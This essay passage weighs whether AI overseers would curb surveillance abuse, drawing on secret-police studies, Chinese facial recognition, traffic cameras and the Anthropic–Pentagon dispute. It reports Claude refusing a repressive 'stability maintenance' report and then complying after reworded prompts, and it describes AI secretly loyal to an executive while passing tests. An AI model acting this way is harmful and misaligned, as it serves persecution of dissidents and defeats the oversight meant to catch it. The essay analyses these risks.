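Rulers also have to worry about the secret police itself. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that precautions against a coup conflict with precautions against a popular uprising. A ruler who fears a coup splits his security forces into rival agencies and fills them with people from his own group. One who fears the public does better with a single agency that recruits widely, because its officers will know more about the population. Greitens finds that divided, exclusive forces are more violent because their officers know too little to pick out real opponents, compete with rival agencies,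 and have few ties to the people they hurt. Violence rose in the Philippines as Ferdinand Marcos divided his forces and packed them with loyalists, and it fell in Taiwan after Chiang Kai-shek's government unified its agencies in the 1950s.

If Greitens is right, an AI overseer might reduce indiscriminate violence, since it would be very well informed. But a ruler who trusted it not to plot against him could also have one efficient agency for the whole country, which many dictators have been afraid to build.

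A surveillance state needs people to do its work. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel 2020) covers all 4,287 army officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, a period mostly under military dictatorship, and compares those who joined the secret police with the rest. Officers who had done badly at the military academy were more likely to join. The army promoted few of them and threatened to discharge the others, so taking unpleasant work in the secret police was a way to save their careers.

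This is good evidence that organisational interests help to staff a repressive agency, and a machine has no career to save. However, the Argentine generals kidnapped people because they wanted to, and the promotion system supplied officers with poor grades who were willing to do it. A ruler with an AI overseer would not have to find willing officers.

### Better information for the same government

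Two studies of China show what happened when local governments got better tools for watching people. *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, by the political scientist Xu Xu (2021), begins with the theory that a government that cannot identify its most determined opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for example by paying for public services that reach supporters and opponents alike. Digital surveillance lets the government find and arrest those opponents, so it has less need to please everybody else.

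Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties, which acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. He compared how each county changed after getting a system with how other counties changed over the same years. With surveillance, counties spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. The comparison could mislead if officials installed the systems where they expected trouble, because arrests might have risen there anyway.

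In Xu's theory, citizens are worse off because the government has better information, even if no officer is corrupt or frightened. An overseer that made fewer mistakes and never lied to its superiors would strengthen this effect.

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. To find out whether it worked, the economists used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on some kinds of day than others. Weather that normally brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. (Because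 the data come from news reports, some of the fall may be in reporting rather than in protest.)

Firms that won these contracts also did well, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the following two years than before, including products for commercial customers. A face-matching program gains nothing from unrest, but the police who buy it and the firm that sells it both have reasons to want more of it installed.

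### The people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or talk to the press. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to him. They mainly worry that somebody could seize power this way, even in an established democracy. A leader already in power could use the same systems to do without his closest allies.

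East Germany's leaders depended on other people to suppress protest, as they found out on 9 October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some of the militiamen refused to turn out. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. No clear order came from Berlin, and the acting head of the party in the district, Helmut Hackenberg, pulled the forces back, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

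The Stasi had plenty of information about the marchers. Those who might have disobeyed that evening were mostly enforcers, so an AI that replaced only the Stasi's listeners would have left the militiamen free to stay at home. Goertzel's AI nanny would have its own robots, so it would not depend on human enforcers. Overseers who refuse to cooperate more often do so by leaking information. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013, and insiders presumably supplied the classified papers on Xinjiang.

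A simple illustration shows why even a small chance of refusal can matter. Suppose a ruler orders an abuse only if

*B > C + p × L*

where *B* is the benefit to him, *C* is the ordinary cost, *p* is the chance that somebody refuses, and *L* is what he loses if they do. Refusing includes leaking and defecting. The loss can be large, because a public refusal tells everyone else that the ruler is weaker than he looks.

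Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order would bring the ruler a benefit of 10, a certain loss of 2, and a further loss of 40 if it were refused. If the chance of refusal is 30 per cent, his expected loss is 2 + 12 = 14, which exceeds the benefit, so he holds back. If the chance is 5 per cent, his expected loss is 2 + 2 = 4, and he gives the order. The tipping point is 20 per cent, and he wants the same thing on either side of it.

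The chance that someone refuses depends partly on how many people have to take part. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal is about 30 per cent for a job that needs 35 people and about 5 per cent for a job that needs five. Software that let five officers do the work of 35 could therefore change the ruler's decision even if each officer were as likely to refuse as before.

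This illustration probably overstates how readily human staff would refuse. Secret police recruit people who are likely to obey, as they did in Argentina, and the recruits' decisions are not independent, because people often follow others in refusing or obeying. The illustration also assumes that the AI always complies.

### Could an AI refuse unlawful orders?

Some legal scholars think an AI could be better than people at refusing illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to obey a core of important laws, such as criminal law and constitutional rights, even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would be loyal to their principals and that no threat of prison could deter. They also want governments to bar agents that will not follow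 the law from high-stakes roles.

An AI has no salary or family to protect, so a well-designed one could refuse an unlawful order every time. In the illustration, if refusal were certain, the ruler's expected loss would rise to 42 and he would drop the plan. But copies of the same system are likely to make the same decision, so a country that replaced thousands of officials with one AI would be relying on whoever trained it.

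Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to follow the law, but they expect the details to be difficult. In one of their scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal. An AI may also know much less about its situation than a human official would, and its operators can feed it false information.

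Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company could have a system trained to pass every test and appear to serve its customers while working for him. If the company's own AI systems did most of its research, he could tell them to build the same loyalty into their successors, perhaps without any other human noticing. Such an overseer would look disinterested to the public and even to the government that bought it. Davidson and colleagues recommend outside audits, and they say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers so that one compromised system could not control everything.

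Even a perfectly law-abiding AI would only be as good as the law. Xinjiang's regional government amended its regulations in 2018 to authorise the camps, so an AI that followed those regulations would have had no reason to object to the camps. In the United States, an argument about what the law allows led to a public fight between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

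American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained why a promise to obey the law was not enough for Anthropic, which he heads. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

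The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours its rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the protections in that deal were "safety theater".

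In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The judges ruled two to one that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the law depended on what the company did, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands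 or risk the same treatment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

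The dispute was over contract terms rather than any known surveillance programme, and Anthropic refused, rather than Claude. The district court found that the restrictions existed only on paper, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the limits technically. In 2025, when the ordinary version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, Anthropic had helped to get the model working for the agency. That was reasonable for a public health agency, but it shows that a principal who dislikes an AI's refusals can ask the supplier to remove them.

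The government also has a serious argument. Hegseth objected that unelected executives were trying to seize a veto over military decisions. If companies can decide which lawful orders a government's AI will carry out, they become principals too, and voters cannot remove them. O'Keefe and his co-authors partly avoid this objection by basing the AI's refusals on public law, but then the AI would permit the lawful data purchases that worried Amodei.

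#### Governments that used Claude to spy

Other governments used Claude for surveillance without asking Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator used Claude to write files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Falun Gong members. The templates for these files covered each target's scandals and anything else that could serve as leverage.

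In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to design a platform for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts its coverage at roughly 25 million SIM cards. Building such a system would once have taken a team of engineers, any of whom might have objected or leaked the plans.

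Claude did refuse some requests, such as one for help with covert interrogation in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. But in a case that Anthropic linked to Chinese municipal security services, it first refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest, then complied when the user tried different prompts. The report named ten private citizens for "control", which included close monitoring and coercive questioning. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without ever refusing.

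These refusals were weak partly because the user lost only the time it took to write another prompt. A human analyst who refuses, by contrast, knows about the order and may tell somebody. In the illustration, the loss from Claude's refusal falls almost to zero, so the likelihood of refusal hardly matters. Anthropic's investigators caused a larger loss when they banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities, but they were people at a company that could see what its customers were doing. Sabin (2026) reports in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some of these users moved to open-source models, which no company can switch off. Mali's government ran its platform on other models.

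Anthropic sees only its own customers, and it had low or medium confidence in some of its conclusions about who they worked for. But it had little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own safeguards. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. In these cases at least, an AI overseer with no hostility toward dissidents was used against the same dissidents as before.

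### A ruler with nothing to gain

A defender of the interest claim could accept all this and reply that rulers, too, might lose their reasons for abuse. Seth Herd makes the best case for this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He imagines one person controlling an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), with no rivals and practically unlimited wealth. Herd argues that most people's intuition that this would be a nightmare comes from history, and that no ruler in history has been in anything like this position.

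Herd says past rulers abused people mainly for practical reasons. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs for income, and often treated them worst when facing ruin themselves. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. Many rulers and their families risked torture and death if they lost power, so the rulers had strong reasons to strike first. Herd also blames bad information for a large share of the deaths under dictatorships. His example is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

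A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or land, or have to fear rebellion. He could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd thinks most people feel at least slightly more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that this would be enough when generosity required so little sacrifice. He also expects secure people to become better over time, especially if they have centuries to reflect and an honest adviser. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent.

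Herd would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand it better, and he says that a truly sadistic ruler would produce a horrible outcome. His main comparison is with a world where many people control AI systems that can invent new weapons. He expects that world either to be unstable or to need a global panopticon, which would concentrate power anyway.

One commenter replied that Herd had only shown that powerful people hurt others when they gain from it, which is what most people mean by wickedness. A ruler who will cause great suffering for a small profit may also cause it for a small pleasure, and superintelligence would not remove his pleasures. Herd answered that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that in his scenario there would be no profit left to pursue. His reply answers the point about profit better than the point about pleasure.

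An opponent in a written debate with Herd drew a different lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well while his agents were terrorising the Congolese. The opponent thinks Leopold treated the two groups differently because he had more power over the Congolese, and an AI would have a greater power advantage than any ruler before it. Being useless to a ruler does not protect people either. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, but it still drove them off their land. Herd replies that settlers wanted the land, whereas his ruler would have plenty. That is a fair answer to the example, but people who are useless to a ruler also lose the bargaining power that workers and soldiers have had under every previous government.

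The same opponent objected that a ruler who needs nothing could still act from conviction: he could impose a religion, try to "cure" gay people, or set out to create a new kind of human being. Herd accepts that a ruler might want something strange, or make a huge moral mistake and refuse to correct it. He thinks this would be unlikely to last, because few people could hold on to an incoherent idea for centuries while an honest superintelligence answered their questions. But the ruler's later improvement would not help the people he persecuted in the first decade. The Nazi murder of the Jews is a hard case for Herd's argument generally, because it had no practical motive that abundance could have removed.

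Much therefore depends on the AI adviser being honest. Rulers have usually preferred flattery, and Herd's opponent cited the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic as a sign that governments do not want AI that second-guesses them. Herd replies that a superintelligence would not flatter a ruler by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But he concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that the same tendency would lead rulers to order flattery from their AI. He also agreed with another commenter that physically safe people still care what others think of them. Even a safe ruler might therefore manipulate a whole culture into admiring him.

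The refusal illustration helps show how much Herd's argument can establish. His scenario removes most of the practical benefit of abuse, but also nearly all of its drawbacks for the ruler and all of the risk of refusal, because the AI obeys. Nobody gets hurt if the benefit is exactly zero, but nothing stops a ruler who still has any wish to hurt or remake people. Herd says much the same when he writes that the ruler's treatment of his subjects would depend entirely on his preferences.

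Herd's evidence about those preferences is thin, as he admits. He says his knowledge of Russian serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models about it, and that the psychological literature supports him only indirectly. Nobody has ever observed a person with secure, unlimited power. The argument also doesn't apply to rulers who haven't yet secured such power. A government that has bought an AI surveillance system but still faces rivals, elections or a restless army has all the old motives for abuse, and Herd expects the transition could be rough.

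### The assumption of a benevolent ruler

Public choice economists would object to asking how a well-meaning ruler would use such a system. One of them, James Buchanan, complained that economists gave policy advice as if a benevolent despot employed them. He thought they should assume that people in government pursue their own interests about as much as people elsewhere do, and then ask which rules would produce tolerable results. With Geoffrey Brennan, he argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that constitutions should guard against bad rulers even if they are rare, because a bad ruler can do much more harm than a good one can prevent.

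On that view, Herd's estimate of a 1 to 10 per cent risk of a very bad outcome is a strong reason not to give anyone such power. Herd could answer that every alternative he can think of is riskier, and the disagreement would then be about the alternatives.

Maxwell Tabarrok made a public choice argument against Bostrom in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). He objects that Bostrom shows what a world government with universal surveillance *could* do to prevent catastrophe, but not that it would have any incentive to do it. Governments have built the most destructive weapons so far, including nuclear ones. A world government with no foreign rivals and no threat of popular revolt would also lack two of the pressures that now push governments to serve their citizens.

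This problem affects Bostrom's proposal less than Goertzel's, because Bostrom would give several independent parties a veto over the system. But a veto works only if the government needs the veto holders to run the system. A government whose software, drones and technicians all obeyed a single office could ignore them.

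## Does automated enforcement treat people more fairly than officers do?

Traffic cameras provide a small-scale test of the claim that abuse comes mainly from what watchers want, because they do a job that police officers also do. A speed camera measures a car's speed, photographs its number plate and starts the process of fining its owner. It has no career, no grudges and no information about the driver's race. If the claim is right, cities that replace officers with cameras should see much less abuse.

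### Whom human operators watch

People still operate many public cameras. Norris and Armstrong, in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, describe 592 hours of observation in the control rooms of three British closed-circuit television (CCTV) systems in 1995 and 1996. They recorded 888 occasions when an operator followed somebody for more than a minute or someone outside the room, such as the police, asked for surveillance. A system with 20 cameras produced about 43 million frames a day, so the operators had to guess who was worth following. Neither their training nor their codes of practice explained what suspicious behaviour looked like.

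Men made up 93 per cent of the people the camera operators followed, and teenagers 39 per cent. Black people were between one and a half and two and a half times as likely to be targets as their share of the population would suggest. The researchers recorded whether each target had done anything to attract attention or was a known offender. They found no obvious reason for following 65 per cent of the teenagers, compared with 21 per cent of people over 30, and 68 per cent of Black targets, compared with 35 per cent of white ones. In one case, two operators decided that a young Black man's high-five might be a drug deal. They trained a camera on the clothes shop where he worked after he went in, and waited for him to run out with stolen goods.

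Norris and Armstrong classed 10 per cent of the surveillance of women as voyeuristic. That is only about five cases, because operators followed so few women. The true number was probably higher, since one control room kept a tape of couples having sex in parked cars for colleagues who had missed them. Operators watched only one woman in the whole study for her own protection. When a man hit a woman in the street, staff and police officers cheered and booed at the screen, and nobody sent help.

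An AI overseer would have no use for the tape. But most of the other unfair treatment is hard to explain by anything the operators wanted. They gained nothing by following a boy in a baseball cap, and seem to have believed he was a thief. Some of the bias also came from police instructions. In one town, the police officer who set up the system told operators to concentrate on Black youths. In another, the police liaison officer said the cameras were not to be used against traffic offences or vehicle tax evasion, because this would spoil the "feel-good" effect on shoppers. This rule protected older and richer offenders, and an AI overseer would have followed it too.

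The operators' suspicions don't seem to have been accurate. Black people made up 32 per cent of targets but 9 per cent of those arrested, and teenagers made up 39 per cent of targets but 18 per cent of those arrested. But this is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 11 arrests. There is better evidence about whom operators target. The criminologist Michael McCahill found that 88 per cent of the people targeted by operators in two shopping malls were in their teens or twenties. Piza and Moton observed a control room in Newark, New Jersey, and concluded in *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion* (2023) that the organisation's culture and the operators' own characteristics may still affect whom they watch.

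### Cameras against police stops

Speeding allows a cleaner comparison because machines can measure it. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) used location data from 222,838 ride-hailing drivers in Florida to work out how fast each was going. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines. Differences in accidents and repeat offending did not explain the gap.

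*Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* compares stops of the same 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, whom state police recorded as Hispanic at one stop and white at another. Officers were more likely to search the same driver when they thought he was Hispanic. This design rules out most explanations based on differences between drivers, although the circumstances of the stops could still differ.

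Chicago has both a large network of traffic cameras and public records of police stops, so researchers could compare the two. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) first estimated who was driving on each street, since many people drive through neighbourhoods where they don't live. They used the phone locations of drivers on 46 million trips, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). They then compared these estimates with more than 700,000 camera tickets and about 650,000 police stops from 2019.

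On streets where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of speed-camera tickets but accounted for about 70 per cent of police stops. On streets where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets but accounted for less than 20 per cent of the stops. Because the comparison is made street by street, it largely rules out heavier patrolling of Black areas as the explanation.

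Police reports recorded the driver's race but the cameras did not, so the researchers inferred it from the neighbourhood to which the city posted each ticket, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. They could not explain why Black drivers received slightly more camera tickets than their share of the traffic would predict. They also had to assume that racial differences in speeding resemble those in other traffic offences. These problems could change the figures somewhat, but they would have to be very large to explain a difference of 16 percentage points between the cameras and the police.

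In *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, Levinson (2024) favours cameras. He writes that training officers about implicit bias seems to change their attitudes without changing whom they stop, search or arrest. A camera also cannot use force on a driver. More than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment, and he thinks automating these checks would remove a major reason for officers to stop drivers.

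### How a neutral camera can issue unequal tickets

ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* (2022) seems to contradict the street-by-street comparison. Between 2015 and 2019, households in mostly Black postal areas received about four camera tickets each, more than twice as many as households in mostly white areas. Households in mostly Hispanic areas received more than three. The city had distributed the cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods.

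Both findings can be true because Xu and colleagues asked whether a camera treats the drivers who pass it equally, while ProPublica asked how tickets are distributed overall, which depends on what the roads are like.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cameras each record 10,000 drivers and every speeder gets a ticket, regardless of race. The first camera is on a wide road where 80 per cent of drivers are Black and 20 per cent of drivers speed, whatever their race. The second is on a narrow street where 20 per cent are Black and 1 per cent speed, again whatever their race. The first camera issues 2,000 tickets, 1,600 of them to Black drivers. The second issues 100, 20 of them to Black drivers. Black drivers make up half the traffic but get 77 per cent of the tickets, even though both cameras apply the same rule to everyone.

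Chicago's roads differ even more than this. In 2020 a camera on a four-lane stretch of West 127th Street, in a mostly Black neighbourhood, issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. Another camera, on a two-lane street with a pedestrian island and bright crosswalks in a whiter and richer area, issued five. Both streets had a limit of 30 miles per hour. The ten speed cameras that issued the most of these tickets were all on four-lane roads, and six were in mostly Black areas.

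The location of freeways also affects who gets ticketed. Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study for the city government, found that red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up about 13 per cent of all cameras but issued 31 per cent of red-light tickets. A disproportionate share of these cameras were in Black neighbourhoods. Planners had built expressways through Black communities decades earlier, so residents were in effect being fined because of where the roads had been built.

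Late penalties can then raise a US$100 ticket to $244 for people who can't pay quickly. Sutton and Tilahun found that low-income residents incurred extra fees on 46 per cent of their tickets, compared with 17 per cent for upper-income residents. Unpaid tickets contributed to impounded cars, suspended licences and bankruptcies.

Police choices about location can have similar effects. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers ten American cities and finds that neighbourhoods with just 10 per cent of the population had between 56 and 76 per cent of the speeding stops. A small change in where a department concentrates its officers can therefore produce a large racial difference, even if each officer is fair. Automating the stops would not correct this unless somebody also reconsidered the locations. (Machines that choose locations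 from past arrest records can reproduce the biases of the police who made the arrests.)

Black Chicagoans are also killed in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so removing cameras from dangerous roads could hurt the neighbourhoods that pay most of the fines. Better crossings and narrower lanes would reduce crashes and tickets. The city's policy chief, Dan Lurie, told ProPublica that the ideal outcome would be safer streets with no fines. However, the city would have to pay to rebuild the roads and would lose revenue from the cameras.

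### The owner's interest in fines

Chicago's cameras had raised more than $1.3 billion by the time ProPublica published its analysis. In October 2020 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed lowering the ticketing threshold from 10 miles per hour over the limit to 6. She said, correctly, that traffic deaths had risen sharply. But she made the proposal as part of the city budget, after researchers had told officials about the racial disparities. Even some supporters of cameras suspected that she wanted the revenue.

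Sutton and Tilahun found that the speed cameras cut fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 per cent compared with what would have happened without them. They also found little relationship between the number of tickets a camera issued and how much it improved safety. A city trying to save lives would therefore want cameras in different places from one trying to raise revenue.

The owner of a red-light camera often controls the traffic light too, and so has a financial incentive to keep the yellow short. Engineers at the Texas Transportation Institute found that lengthening a yellow light by about a second could halve the number of drivers who ran the red, which makes the junction safer but also halves its ticket revenue. In Chicago, officials in 2014 told a new contractor to accept violations where the yellow had lasted 2.9 seconds, although the minimum was supposed to be 3. The cameras applied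 the new rule as consistently as the old one, and the city's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, found that the new rule produced about 77,000 extra tickets, worth $7.7 million. He did not show that officials had changed the rule for the money.

The city's red-light programme also involved ordinary corruption. In 2016 a federal jury convicted John Bills, the official who had overseen it, of taking bribes from Redflex, the company that supplied the cameras. Human interests were behind the corruption, as the interest claim predicts, but automating the watching did not remove them because they belonged to the people who bought, sold and configured the cameras.

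### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A city could try to solve the problem by ordering its machines to apply the law exactly as written. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how well this would work in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would compare the readings with the speed limits and issue tickets. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

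The programmers had the same data but had to decide questions the law left open. Thirty consecutive readings over the limit could count as one offence or 30. A programmer could ignore a speed one mile per hour over the limit, as most police officers would, or count it. The test car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at it, so a program with no tolerance would punish drivers for something they could hardly prevent.

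None of the programmers stood to gain from a ticket. They disagreed because the law could be read in different ways, and each program applied its author's reading the same way every time. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that nearly all of them said they would not want to drive under the programs they had built, and that one said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself.

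The researchers proposed that lawmakers or police write a detailed specification and test the software against it. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that some of the programmers received a specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The proposal is sensible because it gives the decision to someone with authority to make it and lets the public see it. But officials still have to choose, and an official who wants revenue can write a strict specification.

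More recent work suggests that traffic law is not unusual in this respect. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies different plausible readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes from the 2022 general election. The law does not fully specify how to count votes, and the choice of algorithm changes which candidates win seats. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects numerical rules in European traffic regulations that give strange results when applied literally. It warns that some of these problems could have gone unnoticed even if lawmakers had written the rules in code.

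A speed limit is about as precise as a law can be, whereas an AI overseer told to report "everything dangerous" would need someone to decide what counts as dangerous, how much danger to tolerate and when to treat two suspicious acts as one. The AI could make those decisions itself, but nobody could predict them just from knowing that it has no personal interests.

### When every offence is caught

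Legislators usually know that the police will miss most minor offences and forgive many of the rest. A machine that catches every offence can therefore make a law much harsher even if its wording stays the same.

The average penalty for an offence is roughly

*p × F*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. Chicago charges $35 for driving 6 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. If cameras caught one such offence in 100, the average penalty would be 35 cents. A commuter who sped slightly twice a day for 250 working days would expect to pay $175 a year. If cameras caught every offence, the same commuter would owe $17,500. To keep the average penalty unchanged, the city would have to cut the fine to 35 cents.

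Cutting the fine would solve that problem, but some legal scholars think that imperfect enforcement has other benefits. In *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008), Christina Mulligan asked when governments should refrain from using technology to enforce the law. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Michael Rich considered technology that would prevent offences altogether, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Such a car would make penalties unnecessary by removing the chance to disobey.

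*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) makes the broadest case for leaving gaps in enforcement. It divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposes that governments that automate one stage should keep human judgment or deliberate inefficiency in the others. Human officials can make allowances for circumstances no legislator foresaw. People who break unjust laws, as Martin Luther King did, sometimes get those laws changed, and perfect surveillance could stop them early.

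Arguably, people should change bad laws rather than rely on police to ignore them, and strict enforcement might help by making voters notice those laws. But voters sometimes oppose the enforcement instead, as in 2015, when 59 per cent of those voting in Arlington, Texas, supported banning red-light cameras. Leniency can also be unfair. Officers who patrol the same roads at the same times differ greatly in how often they record a lower speed to spare a driver a larger fine, so two people who committed the same offence can pay very different amounts. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can make decisions more consistent and reduce abuses of discretion.

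Hartzog and colleagues' objection to inflexible programs is weaker than it was in 2015, because AI systems can now read an explanation and respond to unusual circumstances. An AI could excuse a driver who was rushing a child to hospital. But this brings back discretion, and the system's owner could tell it to be generous to some people and strict with others. Their point about King does not depend on how capable the software is, because an AI could recognise a protest as morally serious and still have instructions to stop it.

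### Does more certain detection work?

The best argument for comprehensive monitoring is that it might let governments punish people less. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than severe punishment does. He found little support for using very long prison sentences as a deterrent. A government whose overseer reliably detected serious crimes might therefore be able to use shorter sentences, just as a city with more cameras could charge smaller fines.

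Evidence from speed cameras supports Nagin's conclusion. The encyclopedia entry *Speed limit enforcement* summarises a review of 28 studies, all of which found fewer crashes near cameras after installation. Reductions in deaths and serious injuries ranged from 11 to 44 per cent. Some of the improvement may be luck, because cities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year and the next year would often have been better anyway. Sutton and Tilahun used a statistical method designed to correct for this, so their 15 per cent figure is more trustworthy than one from a simple before-and-after comparison.

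CCTV has a smaller and less even effect on crime. Eric Piza and colleagues combined four decades of evaluations in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019) and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Someone planning to steal a car probably thinks about cameras, but people who are drunk or angry may not. Bostrom's freedom tags would have to stop people whom no punishment deters, and a fall in car theft is poor evidence that the tags could do so.

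Piza and colleagues also found larger effects where staff actively watched the screens than where cameras only recorded. Human operators therefore seem to be part of what made CCTV work, although those in the control rooms Norris and Armstrong studied followed Black teenagers for no obvious reason. AI could watch every screen without the operators' boredom or voyeurism, and police might respond faster as a result. The evaluations Piza and colleagues collected cannot show how much crime that would prevent, because nearly all of them measured cameras that were watched by people or not watched at all.

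## How many innocent people would an honest automated watcher accuse?

An AI that watched every screen would sometimes mistake an innocent act for a crime, even if it had nothing to gain from the people it watched. The number of people it accused would depend on how accurate it was, how many people it watched and how rare the crime was.

### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Suppose an overseer judges everybody once and raises an alarm about anyone who seems to be plotting an attack. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of people who really are plotters. Let *d* be the share of plotters who set off an alarm, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of innocent people who set one off. The share of alarms that point to a real plotter is

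*b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

If the overseer watches a billion people, including 100 plotters, and detects 99 per cent of plotters, it finds 99 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags about a million innocent people, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is true. Most alarms are false because there are ten million innocent people for every plotter.

Catching the hundredth plotter would barely change this result, so nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate. That rate would have to fall to about one in ten million before half the alarms were true.

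| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50% |

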